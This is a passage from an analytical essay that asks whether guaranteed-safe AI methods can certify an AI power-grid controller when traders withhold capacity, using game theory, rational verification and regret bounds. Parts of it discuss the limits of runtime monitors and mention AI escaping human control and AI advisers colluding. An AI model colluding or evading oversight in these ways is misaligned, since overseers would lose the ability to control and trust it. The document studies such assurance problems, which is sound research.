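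The market's rules have the same kind of effect. If the firm owed $3 million whenever customers lost power, offering all four units would become its best choice. The example leaves out real firms' contracts, reputations and rivals who react, so the size of the effect is not useful as a forecast. It does show that a sound proof can be wrong by a factor of 200 without anyone breaking a machine or intending harm.

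### How the specification limits the model

How much of the market the model must include depends on what the specification protects. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to cover every relevant effect, but they say it need not be complete and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the setting. For power grids, Dalrymple has suggested physical specifications, such as never letting the voltage drop below a certain level or always keeping a certain number of minutes of backup power.

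Checking that voltage will stay within its limits for the next few minutes requires little economics. The firms have already submitted their offers and schedules, and the operator can see which units are running. The model must describe the electrical behaviour of plants and lines, but it can treat most market data as fixed because the firms can no longer change it. An owner could still shut a unit down without warning, but engineers already plan for the sudden loss of a plant, whatever the reason.

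Limiting customers' bills demands much more of the model than preventing blackouts does. In the five-plant system, Gas North's high offer more than doubled the hour's bill but left the operator with as much working plant as before. A model would have to predict that offer to keep the bill down, but could ignore it if it only had to prevent blackouts in that hour.

| Specification | Period | What the model needs from the market |
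|---|---|---|
| Voltage stays within limits | Next few minutes | Which units are running and what they can do |
| Reserve covers the loss of the largest plant | Tomorrow | How much capacity owners will declare or export |
| Bills stay below a ceiling | One season | Offers, contracts, fuel prices and market power |
| No utility goes bankrupt | A year or more | All of these, plus retail prices, credit and regulators' decisions |

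This tempts people to choose a specification because they can prove it. A guarantee of stable voltage for the next five minutes is useful, but the public would take "a safe electricity system" to mean much more. The physical and financial specifications also don't stay separate over long periods. In California, unpaid bills eventually led small generators to shut down, so a guarantee against blackouts over a whole winter would have needed a model of the utilities' finances.

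Another way to narrow the specification is to hold the controller responsible only for harm it adds. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple sketches a limit on the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. He also wants the programme's specifications to focus on harm from within the system. Ammann's 2026 thesis still gives the comparison with doing nothing as an example of a specification.

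Under this test, the controller did not cause the shortage if the firm with four units would have withheld two of them anyway. But applying the test still requires predicting what the traders would offer both with and without the controller, and nobody will ever observe one of those cases.

### Following the chain outward

Once the specification requires the model to include the firm's decision, it is hard to say what else the model can leave out, because that decision depends on things that involve other people with their own plans. One is the price of gas, which in California partly reflected Reliant's own trading. The decision also depends on whether buyers can pay and on how many emission permits the firm has left, since a firm with few has reason to save them.

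Regulators are also part of the chain. Sellers in California took account of the penalties they expected, and regulators changed the price cap in response to the sellers' behaviour. Regulators would probably also react if an AI controller caused a shortage or a price jump. Other firms may use AI agents to trade, and those agents could learn from the controller's past dispatches, or their developers could retrain them each time the controller's behaviour changed.

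The chain can also lead outside the energy business. Dalrymple wants experts in different fields to be able to connect their models. His examples are a lockdown that changes the demand for electricity and vaccine research that changes the course of an epidemic. A modeller who followed both links from a power plant would end up forecasting medical research.

A second regress arises between the firm and the controller, because the firm's offer depends on what it expects the controller to do, and the controller's plan depends on what it expects the firm to offer. A full model of the firm would therefore contain the firm's model of the controller, which would contain the controller's model of the firm, and so on. A Nash equilibrium is one way to end this regress, because it requires each party's choice to be a best response to the other's.

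The outward chain does have a possible stopping point, because a specification tolerates some risk. Suppose the certificate shows a risk of r when an outside influence is absent, and the risk rises to R when it is present. If the influence is present in a share q of all hours, the average risk stays below the limit p as long as

q ≤ (p − r) / (R − r)

For the firm with four units, p is 0.1 per cent, r is 0.048 per cent and R is 9.75 per cent. The firm could therefore withhold two units in about 0.53 per cent of hours, or roughly one hour in every eight days, before the average risk exceeded the limit. A modeller who could show that credit problems cause such withholding less often than this would not need to model credit. The 0.53 per cent would have to cover all the influences left out of the model combined.

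This is hard to show. The obvious evidence is a record of how often firms withheld capacity in the past, but the argument is a reason to doubt fixed descriptions of that kind. A convincing bound would have to rest on something that doesn't change when the traders adapt.

Shortening the guarantee period removes some links, because the links work at different speeds. Permits and credit change little in five minutes, so a five-minute certificate can treat them as given. But AI trading agents may respond within those five minutes, and slow changes can build up while every short certificate remains correct. The debts of California's utilities grew for months before the unpaid generators stopped producing. An hourly gatekeeper could have approved safe plans throughout those months until, one afternoon in March 2001, no safe plan was left.

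In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, were asked how far the model should extend. Ammann replied that systems such as power grids do not exist in isolation, and that a model must include uncertainty about its connections with whatever lies outside it. Goldhaber expected the method to start in fields that are easy to model and spread from there. On their view, the model's boundary moves outward as modelling improves.

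Ammann also described how too much caution can make a model useless. Someone screening chemicals for toxicity could avoid every dangerous substance by using a model that is uncertain about all of them and therefore approves none. A market model can stop at a principled boundary if the modellers have fixed the specification, the period and the tolerated risk, and can state a limit on what crosses the boundary that is both true and tight enough to be useful. Sceptics doubt that modellers can find such a limit.

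### The sceptic's conclusion

A sceptic can accept every premise of the argument and draw a different conclusion. If a guarantee requires a trustworthy account of how traders will respond, and nobody has one, no guarantee is available. Putting game theory into the proof would only add assumptions that are likely to be false. This position is partly a reconstruction too, because the main published critics of guaranteed-safe AI write about things like chatbots, drones and DNA synthesis machines, not electricity traders.

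Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. The tool did not cover the landing itself, or even a broken transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounted for about 20 per cent of the risk, so even perfect software would have left the other 80 per cent. Similarly, a grid operator could verify every line of its dispatch program and still learn nothing about the two units that the firm kept off the market.

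Dickson also argues that the most serious threats from AI all involve interaction with complex environments, including people. He does not see how anyone could prove things about such interaction without precise models of human bodies and minds. For example, to prove that a chatbot's answer will not misinform anybody, the modeller would need to know who might read it, which could be anyone in the world.

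A grid is an easier case than a chatbot. The operator knows which firms trade in its market, and they can affect the grid only in a limited number of ways, such as by declaring outages or filing schedules. A proof about blackouts does not need to model a trader's reasons if it can set an upper bound on the capacity the trader will withhold. Dickson's demand for precision is therefore too strong. A commenter on his post made a similar complaint about his discussion of DNA, in which he considers simulating whole human bodies for years. The proposals he criticises include much narrower tasks, such as proving that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens.

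Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues, in answer to Dickson, that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature itself. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot. She also argues that a proof can establish that the probability of failure is at most 1 per cent, so perfect certainty and a mere estimate are not the only options.

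Zac Hatfield-Dodds is not persuaded. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he said he liked formal verification but thought many papers "substantially over-claim". In a comment under Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that anyone could produce sound overapproximations that were not vacuous. Another commenter, who had studied program synthesis at doctoral level, asked Ammann to sketch a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

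The firm with four units will certainly offer between zero and four of them, and no psychology is needed to know this. But that range includes the case in which the firm offers one unit and a blackout is certain, so it supports no useful guarantee. Even knowing that the firm will offer at least three units is not enough, because the risk with three is 0.725 per cent and the limit is 0.1 per cent. With these plants and this demand, a certificate would require the firm to withhold nothing, and the firm has a strong financial reason to withhold. Hatfield-Dodds would be right about this grid, but his objection would have less force for a grid with more spare capacity, which could tolerate some withholding.

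### Replies to the sceptic

Ammann also has replies that do not depend on the model being right in every detail. Like the original proposal, she relies on a runtime monitor, a backup controller and guarantees that may look only two steps ahead. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the guarantee is conditional on certain assumptions, so it makes sense to monitor whether they hold.

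However, monitoring works less well against withholding than against many physical faults. By the time the monitor detects that two of the firm's units are missing, the operator has no quick way to get them back, and a backup controller helps only if the grid has kept enough reserve to recover. A verifier that required a safe way to recover would have to check for one before the firm made its decision, so it would need some prediction of what the firm would do.

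Ammann's example of a useful approximation also illustrates that traders, unlike machines, can respond to how they are modelled. Google DeepMind trained a robot to play table tennis in simulation, where the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot learned to play well enough to win matches against people. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error bound. But the rubber behaves the same way whatever the engineers assume about it, whereas a firm could change how it withholds power and make the controller's equally successful approximation obsolete by the next morning.

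Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They answer that the model should include its own uncertainty, which would weaken the guarantee by an appropriate amount. This is a good answer when the modellers know roughly how uncertain they are. In the example, an engineer who allowed for each unit failing twice as often would still be wrong about the firm, because the error is in the number of units on offer. With four units that each fail 10 per cent of the time, the calculated risk is 0.37 per cent, which is above the limit but only a small fraction of the true 9.75 per cent.

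They also point out that the most worrying accounts of AI escaping human control assume that it can carry out complicated plans reliably. If AI can do that, they reason, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing for markets, because a trader can adjust to events as they happen and needs only one profitable opening, while a safety proof has to cover every such opening in advance.

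Their last reply is that all approaches to AI safety depend on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions visible. If no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, then presumably nothing else could ensure it either. A sceptic can accept this and add that no model of a market is accurate enough. The reply is still a reason to write the model down. A regulator who read the certificate for the firm with four units would find the assumption that all four were on offer and could ask what supported it. The model would therefore be useful for review, though it would not provide a guarantee.

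Progress in AI since 2024 has helped the defenders with finding proofs, but not with getting the models and specifications right. Dickson accepted that AI would probably get better at finding proofs, but he expected the difficulties in the models and specifications to remain, and doubted that AI would help much there before it became superhuman. His timing may prove too pessimistic, given how much faster AI has advanced than ARIA expected. But Ammann also argues in her 2026 thesis that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must check with particular care. A better theorem prover would have certified the engineer's mistaken description of the firm more quickly, without correcting it.

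### ARIA's criteria for a suitable application

Dalrymple's 2024 criteria for early demonstrations show what sort of problem he thought the method could handle. The subject should be "known in principle", meaning that scientists largely agree on how it works and can observe it in enough detail. It should also be "predictable in principle", meaning that tiny differences in the starting conditions do not make the forecast unreliable.

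Electrical engineering passes both tests fairly well. Traders do badly on the first, as the dispute over California's idle capacity and the hidden influence of Duke's forward contracts showed. Their result on the second is less clear. The imaginary firm with four units is perfectly predictable to anyone who knows its costs, its options and its interest in profit. Real traders are hard to predict mostly because outsiders lack this knowledge, which is a different problem from the chaos that makes the weather hard to predict.

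Dalrymple wrote these criteria to select projects that a team could finish within the programme's lifetime. They help to explain why his energy tasks left out offers and prices, but a sceptic would be going too far to read them as an admission that markets are out of reach.

In a 2026 thesis, Ammann discusses subjects that fail such tests, including scientific models in fields such as climate, epidemiology and macroeconomics. For these models, Ammann gives up the aim of certified autonomous control and suggests that uncertainty about causes may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". The remark does not concern the dispatch of power plants, which Ammann lists separately as an operational application. Ammann does not define consistency. A natural reading is that a checker would look for contradictions among a model's assumptions, or between them and the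 evidence.

Such a check would help little with the firm that has four units. Before the market opens, the rules and the units' maintenance records are consistent both with the firm offering all four and with it offering only two. A checker could pass both models, although the risk of a blackout is 0.048 per cent in one and 9.75 per cent in the other. If traders' behaviour is more like macroeconomics than engineering, consistency alone could not support a limit on blackouts.

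Hatfield-Dodds wrote in his comment that he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet. A demonstration on a grid with real traders would be a demanding test, but ARIA's programme is less likely to produce one now that ARIA has turned towards cybersecurity.

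## The view that traders should be modelled as players in a game

The sceptic's conclusion rests on the claim that nobody has a trustworthy account of how traders will respond to a controller. Game theory offers an account in which traders do whatever pays them most, given what the others do. On this view, the world model should specify each firm's available choices and its payoffs, meaning what it earns in each outcome. The certificate should then show that the safety specification holds whenever the firms choose well for themselves.

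### The case for modelling payoffs

The main argument is that outsiders can often learn what an agent wants more easily than what it will do. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) argue in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* that a step-by-step model of how people or complex robots behave may be impossible to write, but that their high-level objectives may be easier to identify. This seems right for power companies too. An engineer can estimate a plant's running cost from its design and the price of gas, and can assume that the owner prefers more profit to less. It is much harder to predict how the owner will bid on a hot day next August.

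Payoffs also help predict what happens when the rules change. In the five-plant system, a cap on gas plants' offers changed Gas North's best response from a high offer to a false outage. A record of its past high offers, however long, would contain no false outages, but someone who knew Gas North's costs and the new cap could have predicted the change.

*Rational verification* (Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from eBay, where auctions end at a fixed deadline and many bidders wait until the last moment to bid. A designer can predict this behaviour from the deadline rule by considering what bidders want. A model that merely permits bids at any time includes the behaviour but doesn't show that it is likely.

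Finally, payoffs narrow the range of behaviour the proof has to cover. As the sceptic pointed out, some of the things the firm with four units could do would make a blackout certain. A proof based on payoffs can leave out any of these that would also lose the firm money.

### Rational verification

In ordinary model checking, a program checks whether a property holds on every possible run of a mathematical model of a system. Rational verification considers only the runs that could arise if the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Michael Wooldridge, Julian Gutierrez, Alessandro Abate and others developed it for systems of software agents with different owners. Abate also co-wrote the paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI.

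The verifier needs a model of the system with each agent's possible moves, a description of each agent's preferences, and the property to check. Abate and colleagues distinguish two questions about a system M and a property φ:

- E-Nash: does φ hold in some Nash equilibrium of M?
- A-Nash: does φ hold in every Nash equilibrium of M?

A safety proof must show that the property holds in every Nash equilibrium (the A-Nash problem), because the grid operator cannot choose which equilibrium the traders settle into. Checking whether it holds in at least one equilibrium (the E-Nash problem) is still useful to a market designer, because a negative answer means that no equilibrium under the market's rules satisfies the property.

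Brice and colleagues add a player called Leader, whose strategy is fixed, and ask whether Leader's objective is met in every rational response by the other players. This closely matches the gatekeeper's problem, with the AI controller as Leader and the traders as the other players. Brice and colleagues also point out that if the other players have no equilibrium, the verifier accepts the controller simply because there is no equilibrium in which Leader's objective could fail. They therefore propose a stricter test, in which the objective must be met in every response that is as close to rational as the game allows.

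*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes working software called the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE). A user writes each agent as a small program with a goal in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the margin never disappears" or "every outage eventually ends". EVE determines whether the system has an equilibrium and whether a given property holds in some or all equilibria. It can also construct the equilibrium strategies.

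### Two firms with two units each

A variant of the one-firm example illustrates such a check. As before, demand is 1,000 MW, other firms supply 800 MW, and the price jumps from the running cost of $30 to $750 when no capacity is spare. But two firms, A and B, now own two each of the four 100 MW units. Each firm decides how many units to withhold for the hour without seeing the other's decision.

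| Units withheld (A, B) | Profit if units never fail (A, B) | Expected profit if each fails 5% of the time (A, B) | Blackout risk with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $0, $0 | $992, $992 | 0.048% |
| 0, 1 | $0, $0 | $13,338, $6,669 | 0.725% |
| 1, 1 | $72,000, $72,000 | $68,400, $68,400 | 9.75% |
| 0, 2 | $144,000, $0 | $136,800, $0 | 9.75% |
| 1, 2 | $72,000, $0 | $68,400, $0 | 100% |
| 2, 2 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 | 100% |

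The three combinations missing from the table are the same with A and B exchanged.

If units never fail, four combinations are equilibria: (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0). At (0, 0), a firm could raise the price only by withholding both its units, which would leave it nothing to sell. At (1, 1), each firm sells one unit at the cap, and offering its other unit would lower the price to $30. At (0, 2), B earns nothing, and it would still earn nothing if it offered one or both units, because the price would collapse.

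Let the property be that capacity exceeds demand by at least 100 MW. It holds at (0, 0), where the surplus is 200 MW, and fails in the other three equilibria, where there is no surplus. The answer to E-Nash is therefore yes, and to A-Nash, no.

When each unit has a 5 per cent chance of failing, (0, 0) is no longer an equilibrium. If A withholds one unit, a single breakdown among the other three sends the price to the cap, and A's expected profit rises from $992 to $6,669. (2, 0) and (0, 2) also stop being equilibria, because the firm withholding both units can now expect to earn $6,669 by bringing one back. The only equilibrium left is (1, 1), which has no spare capacity and a 9.75 per cent risk of a blackout, so the answer to E-Nash changes to no.

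The strict definition of equilibrium would exclude (0, 0) even if the failure rate were one in a million instead of 5 per cent, because A would still gain about 14 cents an hour by leaving it. Few firms would risk an investigation for 14 cents. A modeller can allow for this by treating any choice within, say, $100 of the best as rational, but whether (0, 0) counts as an equilibrium then depends on the threshold chosen.

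The same arithmetic shows how to repair the market. Suppose each firm owes $900,000 whenever customers lose power:

1. Withholding both units now always pays less than withholding one, so neither firm does it.
2. If B offers both units, A expects $559 from offering both and $144 from withholding one.
3. If B withholds one unit, A expects $6,813 from offering both and a loss of $19,350 from withholding one.
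4. A therefore offers both units, and so does B by the same reasoning.
5. With all four units on offer, the risk is 0.048 per cent, below the limit of 0.1 per cent.

A simple program could check this certificate. It is more robust than most equilibrium arguments because it assumes only that each firm seeks profit and expects the other to avoid any choice that always pays less than another. The firms don't need to have settled on the same equilibrium. The smallest fine that works is about $839,000 per firm. A model fitted to past bids could not have supplied that number, and modelling payoffs helps most with finding such numbers.

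### Model checking when chance matters

Power plants fail at random, so a realistic model needs probabilities as well as strategies. A concurrent stochastic game has both. In each state, all players choose an action at the same time, and their joint choice fixes the probabilities of the next state. PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, analyses such games. It can check whether one group of players can guarantee an outcome with at least a given probability, whatever the other players do. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018) extended the tool to compute Nash equilibria.

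Abate and colleagues explain how the tool solves these games. If a game has a fixed number of steps, the tool finds an exact result by working backwards from the end, solving a small one-step game in each state. If a game has no fixed end, it approximates the result by repeating the calculation. As of 2021, it could handle more than two competing groups only in games certain to reach a point where every player's result is settled. A day-ahead market fits this restriction because each trading day ends.

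PRISM-games computes equilibria that maximise the sum of the players' payoffs, which is a poor choice for a safety proof because what holds in those equilibria may not hold in the others. In the two-firm example without failures, the firms' combined profit is zero at (0, 0) and $144,000 in each of the three equilibria with no margin. If the two firms are the only players, the tool will select one of those three. If customers are also a player and lose heavily from a thin margin, it will select (0, 0).

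*Efficient Energy Distribution in a Smart Grid using Multi-Player Games* (2016) applies this approach to energy, but only with considerable simplification. It models a group of houses that share solar power, with each house as a player. The researchers first treated the houses as one team to find the most solar energy the group could use. They then let the houses play separately and computed each one's consumption, waste and bill. Real households choose at the same moment without seeing each other's choices, but PRISM's game module could at the time handle only players who take turns, so the researchers made the houses move in a random order. The games they solved also left out chance. Neighbours sharing solar power are also very different from generating firms that can each move the price.

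Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues extended rational verification to concurrent stochastic games in *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems*. The 2021 survey reports results for properties that hold with probability one, or with some probability above zero. It listed results for numerical probabilities as future work, and a cap of 0.1 per cent on blackouts is a numerical limit of this kind.

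### Equilibrium models of electricity markets

Economists have modelled power markets as games for decades, mostly to study prices. In the oldest approach, which Antoine Augustin Cournot proposed in 1838, each firm chooses how much to produce and the price follows from the total. The two-firm example is a crude version. In a Cournot equilibrium, each firm's markup obeys

(price − cost) / price = market share / elasticity

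where the elasticity is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. Take four equal firms whose cost is $30. With an elasticity of 0.5, the equilibrium price is $60. With 0.3, it is $180. Most electricity customers barely respond to hourly prices, so the elasticity is small and hard to measure, and a small error in it changes the predicted price a great deal.

Generators usually submit a schedule of prices and quantities rather than a single quantity. Paul Klemperer and Margaret Meyer modelled this kind of competition in 1989, and Richard Green and David Newbery applied the model to the electricity market of England and Wales in 1992. In a supply function equilibrium, each firm's whole schedule is a best response to the others' schedules. According to *Computing Supply Function Equilibria via Spline Approximations* (2015), Klemperer and Meyer found that there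 are usually infinitely many such equilibria, unless demand can take arbitrarily extreme values. Later researchers found that limits on plant capacity greatly reduce the number of equilibria and sometimes leave only one.

Modellers also reduce the number of equilibria by restricting what firms may submit. *Supply Function Equilibrium in Networked Electricity Markets* (2023) assumes that a supplier facing total demand D offers the quantity D − w/p at price p, and can choose only the number w. The paper adopts this form "for analytical tractability" and notes that real offers are usually step functions. A supplier in this model cannot price its last few megawatts separately from the rest, which some Californian sellers did. A correct proof about such a model could still miss this kind of withholding.

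More detailed models have the same difficulty. *Modelling an electricity market oligopoly with a competitive fringe and generation investments* (2020) describes a market in which large firms anticipate each other's decisions and many small firms take prices as given. The solution method converged to several equilibria. Some had identical prices and differed only in how output was divided between firms, because suppliers asking the same price were interchangeable in the market. Another pair had different forward prices for the same period, 41.1 and 31. A specification about bills would have to hold at both prices, and one about overloaded lines might be sensitive even to the division of output, because the load on a line depends on which plants are running.

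A regulator studying a merger can learn something from one plausible equilibrium, but a gatekeeper has to account for every equilibrium or have a reason why traders will end up in a particular one. The usual definitions of equilibrium do not provide such a reason.

### How hard the computation is

Finding all the equilibria can be extremely difficult. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, give the following results for E-Nash:

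| Players' goals | Property to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | Linear temporal logic | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | Linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| Long-run average payoff | Linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

GR(1) is a fragment of temporal logic for statements of the form "if these things keep happening, those things keep happening". The number of steps needed to solve a 2EXPTIME-complete problem can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n measures the size of the input. That is about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and 18 billion billion when n is 6. Problems in PSPACE need only a moderate amount of memory but may still take exponential time. For problems in NP, every yes answer has a short proof.

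Traders care more about average profit than about logical goals, so the last two rows are the relevant ones, but they concern "some equilibrium". For "every equilibrium" with average payoffs, Brice and colleagues show that the problem is coNP-complete, which means that whenever the answer is no, there is a short proof of it. A single bad equilibrium is enough to show that a controller is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires ruling out all bad equilibria, and most computer scientists believe that yes answers to such problems have no short proofs in general. This is a problem for the gatekeeper, whose design relies on AI doing a hard search and a simple program checking a short result.

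Partial information and chance make the problem harder in real markets. Traders do not see each other's contracts and costs, and Abate and colleagues report that with three or more players who each observe only part of the system, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, notes that it is also undecidable whether a stochastic game has an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range when players can randomise and each maximises its expected payoff. This second problem becomes NP-complete if every player is extremely averse to risk or extremely attracted to it, but a firm that maximises expected profit is risk-neutral.

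These are worst-case results about games that can go on forever. One hour of a market with finitely many possible offers is a finite game, so a computer can in principle check every combination of offers. There are nine in the two-firm example. Twenty firms with ten options each have 10²⁰ combinations, which is too many to enumerate, so a proof would need a shortcut such as the dominance argument for the fine. A designer can also choose market rules for which such a shortcut exists. Hardness is therefore a strong objection to verifying an existing market, but a weaker one when the market is designed to be verified.

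Verification of negotiating AI agents is at an earlier stage. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known work that uses formal verification to check whether agents built on large language models follow a negotiation protocol. The paper's software checks individual messages while the agents run, because full model checking would be too slow.

### Wrong payoffs and hidden positions

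A proof based on payoffs fails if the payoffs are wrong, and a firm's contracts can change them. In the two-firm example with 5 per cent failures and no fine, suppose A has already sold 100 MW at a fixed price. When the market price jumps to $750, A gains nothing on that power and must buy any shortfall at the market price. A's best choice is then to offer both units, whatever B does. B still gains by withholding one, so three units are on offer and the risk is 0.725 per cent. If B has also sold 100 MW in advance, both firms offer everything and the risk is 0.048 per cent. A verifier without data on the contracts would calculate 9.75 per cent in both cases.

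That error is on the cautious side, but the opposite error is just as possible. Suppose the $900,000 fine is in force and A's trading arm has quietly bought 100 MW in advance, which it will resell at the market price. A profits from a shortage even on power it doesn't generate, so it withholds one unit despite the fine. The risk is then 0.725 per cent, seven times the limit. Such positions are a practical concern, because FERC's staff suspected that forward contracts explained why Duke bid closer to cost than its rivals in California.

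Defenders can reply that the proof can cover a range of payoffs instead of assuming exact ones. In this example, a fine of about $2.21 million makes offering everything the best choice for any advance purchase up to 100 MW. Regulators could also require firms to report their positions to the operator. Both replies work to some extent, but the modeller must then justify the 100 MW limit, and a firm with an affiliate in another state or in the gas market may hold a position that no electricity regulator sees.

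Profit may also be the wrong objective. Several of the sellers in California were public bodies, and individual traders care about their bonuses. Abate and colleagues limit their method to software agents, partly because it assumes that decision-makers optimise perfectly, which humans do not. They say that verifying systems that include people would require models from behavioural economics, and in 2021 they knew of no work that attempted this.

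### Collusion and moves that nobody listed

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own choice alone, but firms may still gain by changing their choices together. With the $900,000 fine, A and B each expect $559 an hour from offering everything. If they take turns withholding one unit, each averages about $3,480 an hour, and the risk of a blackout is 0.725 per cent in every hour.

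The firms need no written agreement or secret payments. If one stops taking its turn, the other can refuse to continue, and both go back to $559. Firms that meet every hour and care about future profits can therefore sustain the arrangement as an equilibrium of the repeated game, although it is not an equilibrium of any single hour. Game theorists have known since the 1950s that repetition creates many such equilibria. Rational verification uses the same idea, since Gutierrez and colleagues characterise equilibria by whether the other players can punish anyone who deviates. The fine would fail an A-Nash check of the repeated market, which covers the turn-taking equilibrium, but would pass a check of each hour by itself.

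A larger fine, about $1.33 million for each firm, would remove the pair's joint gain. Together they face the same choice as a single owner of all four units, and offering everything becomes that owner's best choice only when the fine reaches about $2.66 million.

Verification researchers have also moved beyond Nash equilibrium. Abate and colleagues describe checks based on the core, the set of outcomes where no group can make all its members better off by breaking away. Brice studies strong secure equilibria, in which no coalition can harm another player without harming one of its own members. Either would make a proof more robust to coordinated behaviour, but the checks remain hard to compute. The core version is 2EXPTIME-complete for goals in temporal logic. *Using Game Theory to Make AI Safe Enough*, a short project description from Boston College, likewise treats collusion as the central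 problem. The project would have AI advisers scrutinise one another, which works only if they have an incentive not to collude.

A more serious difficulty is that the modeller may not think of every move a trader can make. The firms in the example can only offer or withhold units, but sellers in California also exported power, traded gas to raise its price and scheduled power in loops. Any method that lists behaviours can miss one, but the omission matters more in a game than in a worst-case proof. Such a proof shows that the specification holds for every behaviour on a list, and it remains correct for those behaviours even if the list is incomplete. A game that leaves out a profitable move may predict the wrong equilibrium. For example, the cap on gas plants' offers looks harmless in a model where a firm can change only its price.

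Defenders can add each new move as they discover it, and AI tools that search the market rules for profitable loopholes may find moves that people overlook. This improves the model over time but does not show that the list is complete when the controller starts work.

### Bounds for traders who merely avoid mistakes

Many of these problems come from assuming an equilibrium. A weaker assumption is that traders learn from experience. A trader's regret is the extra profit it would have made by sticking to the best single choice throughout, given what the other players did. A trader has no regret if its regret, averaged over time, shrinks towards zero. Simple learning rules achieve this without knowing the other players' payoffs.

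If all the traders have no regret, their long-run pattern of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of choices in which no player would do better on average by committing to one choice in advance. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but so are many other distributions. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) notes that a pure Nash equilibrium can be intractable to find, while coarse correlated equilibria can often be computed in polynomial time.

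Tim Roughgarden's theory of smooth games uses this to bound how badly such traders can do collectively. For an auction, the argument runs as follows. Let R be the total that traders pay, and let welfare be the traders' gains plus R. The auction is (λ, μ)-smooth if each trader has a fallback bid such that, whatever everyone actually bids,

total gains if each trader alone switched to its fallback ≥ λ × best possible welfare − μ × R

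A trader with no regret gains at least as much on average as its fallback would have brought, so the traders' actual gains also satisfy this inequality. With μ = 1, adding R to both sides cancels the last term, and average welfare is at least λ times the best possible. For other values of μ, the guaranteed fraction is λ / max{1, μ}. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) states this bound for a fixed set of traders with fixed valuations and extends the theory to valuations that change at random from round to round. Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), add that any remaining regret weakens the bound only in proportion to its size.

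This approach suits a safety proof because nobody has to predict which equilibrium the traders reach, or whether they reach one. But the usual bounds only limit how far average welfare can fall. If a blackout destroys the whole value of an hour's supply, a guarantee of 60 per cent of the best possible welfare would still allow blackouts in four hours out of ten.

The same reasoning applies directly to blackouts. In the two-firm example with failures and no fine, a linear programme (a method for maximising a quantity under linear limits) can search all the coarse correlated equilibria, and the risk of a blackout across them ranges from about 1.6 to 41 per cent. In the worst pattern, one firm withholds both units and the other withholds one in about 35 per cent of hours, with the firms exchanging roles. The Nash equilibrium gave 9.75 per cent, so the guaranteed upper bound is about four times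 higher under the weaker assumption. This bound applies to the long-run average, and the risk in any particular week can be much higher. The bound also does not cover collusion. Under the $900,000 fine, each firm that takes turns withholding earns about $207 an hour less than it would have by always offering everything, so it has regret, which a coarse correlated equilibrium rules out.

A different weak assumption, that each firm avoids dominated choices, gives a better result here. A choice is dominated if some other choice pays more whatever the other firms do. Withholding both units is dominated when units can fail, because it earns nothing and withholding one earns at least $6,669. Under this assumption, at least two units are on offer and the risk is at most 9.75 per cent in every hour.

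That assumption can save money by reducing the reserve the operator needs. Suppose the operator holds reserve outside the auction and uses it only when every unit on offer is already running, without affecting the price. If the risk limit is 0.3 per cent, 100 MW is enough under the assumption, because two units are on offer and customers lose power only when both fail, which has a 0.25 per cent chance. To prove the system safe whatever the firms did, the operator would need 200 MW. At the original limit of 0.1 per cent, the proof requires 200 MW with or without the assumption, so the assumption saves nothing.

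Even this modest assumption depends on knowing the payoffs. If a firm had bought 100 MW in advance at $30 and its rival offered both units, the firm would make $72,000 by withholding both of its own, compared with about $17,000 by withholding one. Withholding both would no longer be a dominated choice, so 100 MW of reserve would be too little.

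## The view that the proof should hold whatever traders do

Even the weakest assumptions about rational traders depend on knowing their payoffs. A verifier does not need to know the payoffs if the modeller lists everything the traders could do and the certificate shows that the specification holds in every case.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this treatment for human behaviour. They doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both highly accurate and clear enough for humans to audit, and they say such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. Nondeterminism keeps the model readable, and the listed behaviours may themselves involve chance. Other parts of the same model can be much more exact, so a certificate might combine a precise description of the grid's sensors with a very loose one of the traders.

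### The condition and its certificate

Adding the traders to Dalrymple's condition from 2024 gives

for every C in I and every σ in Σ, P(harm, given C, π and σ) ≤ p

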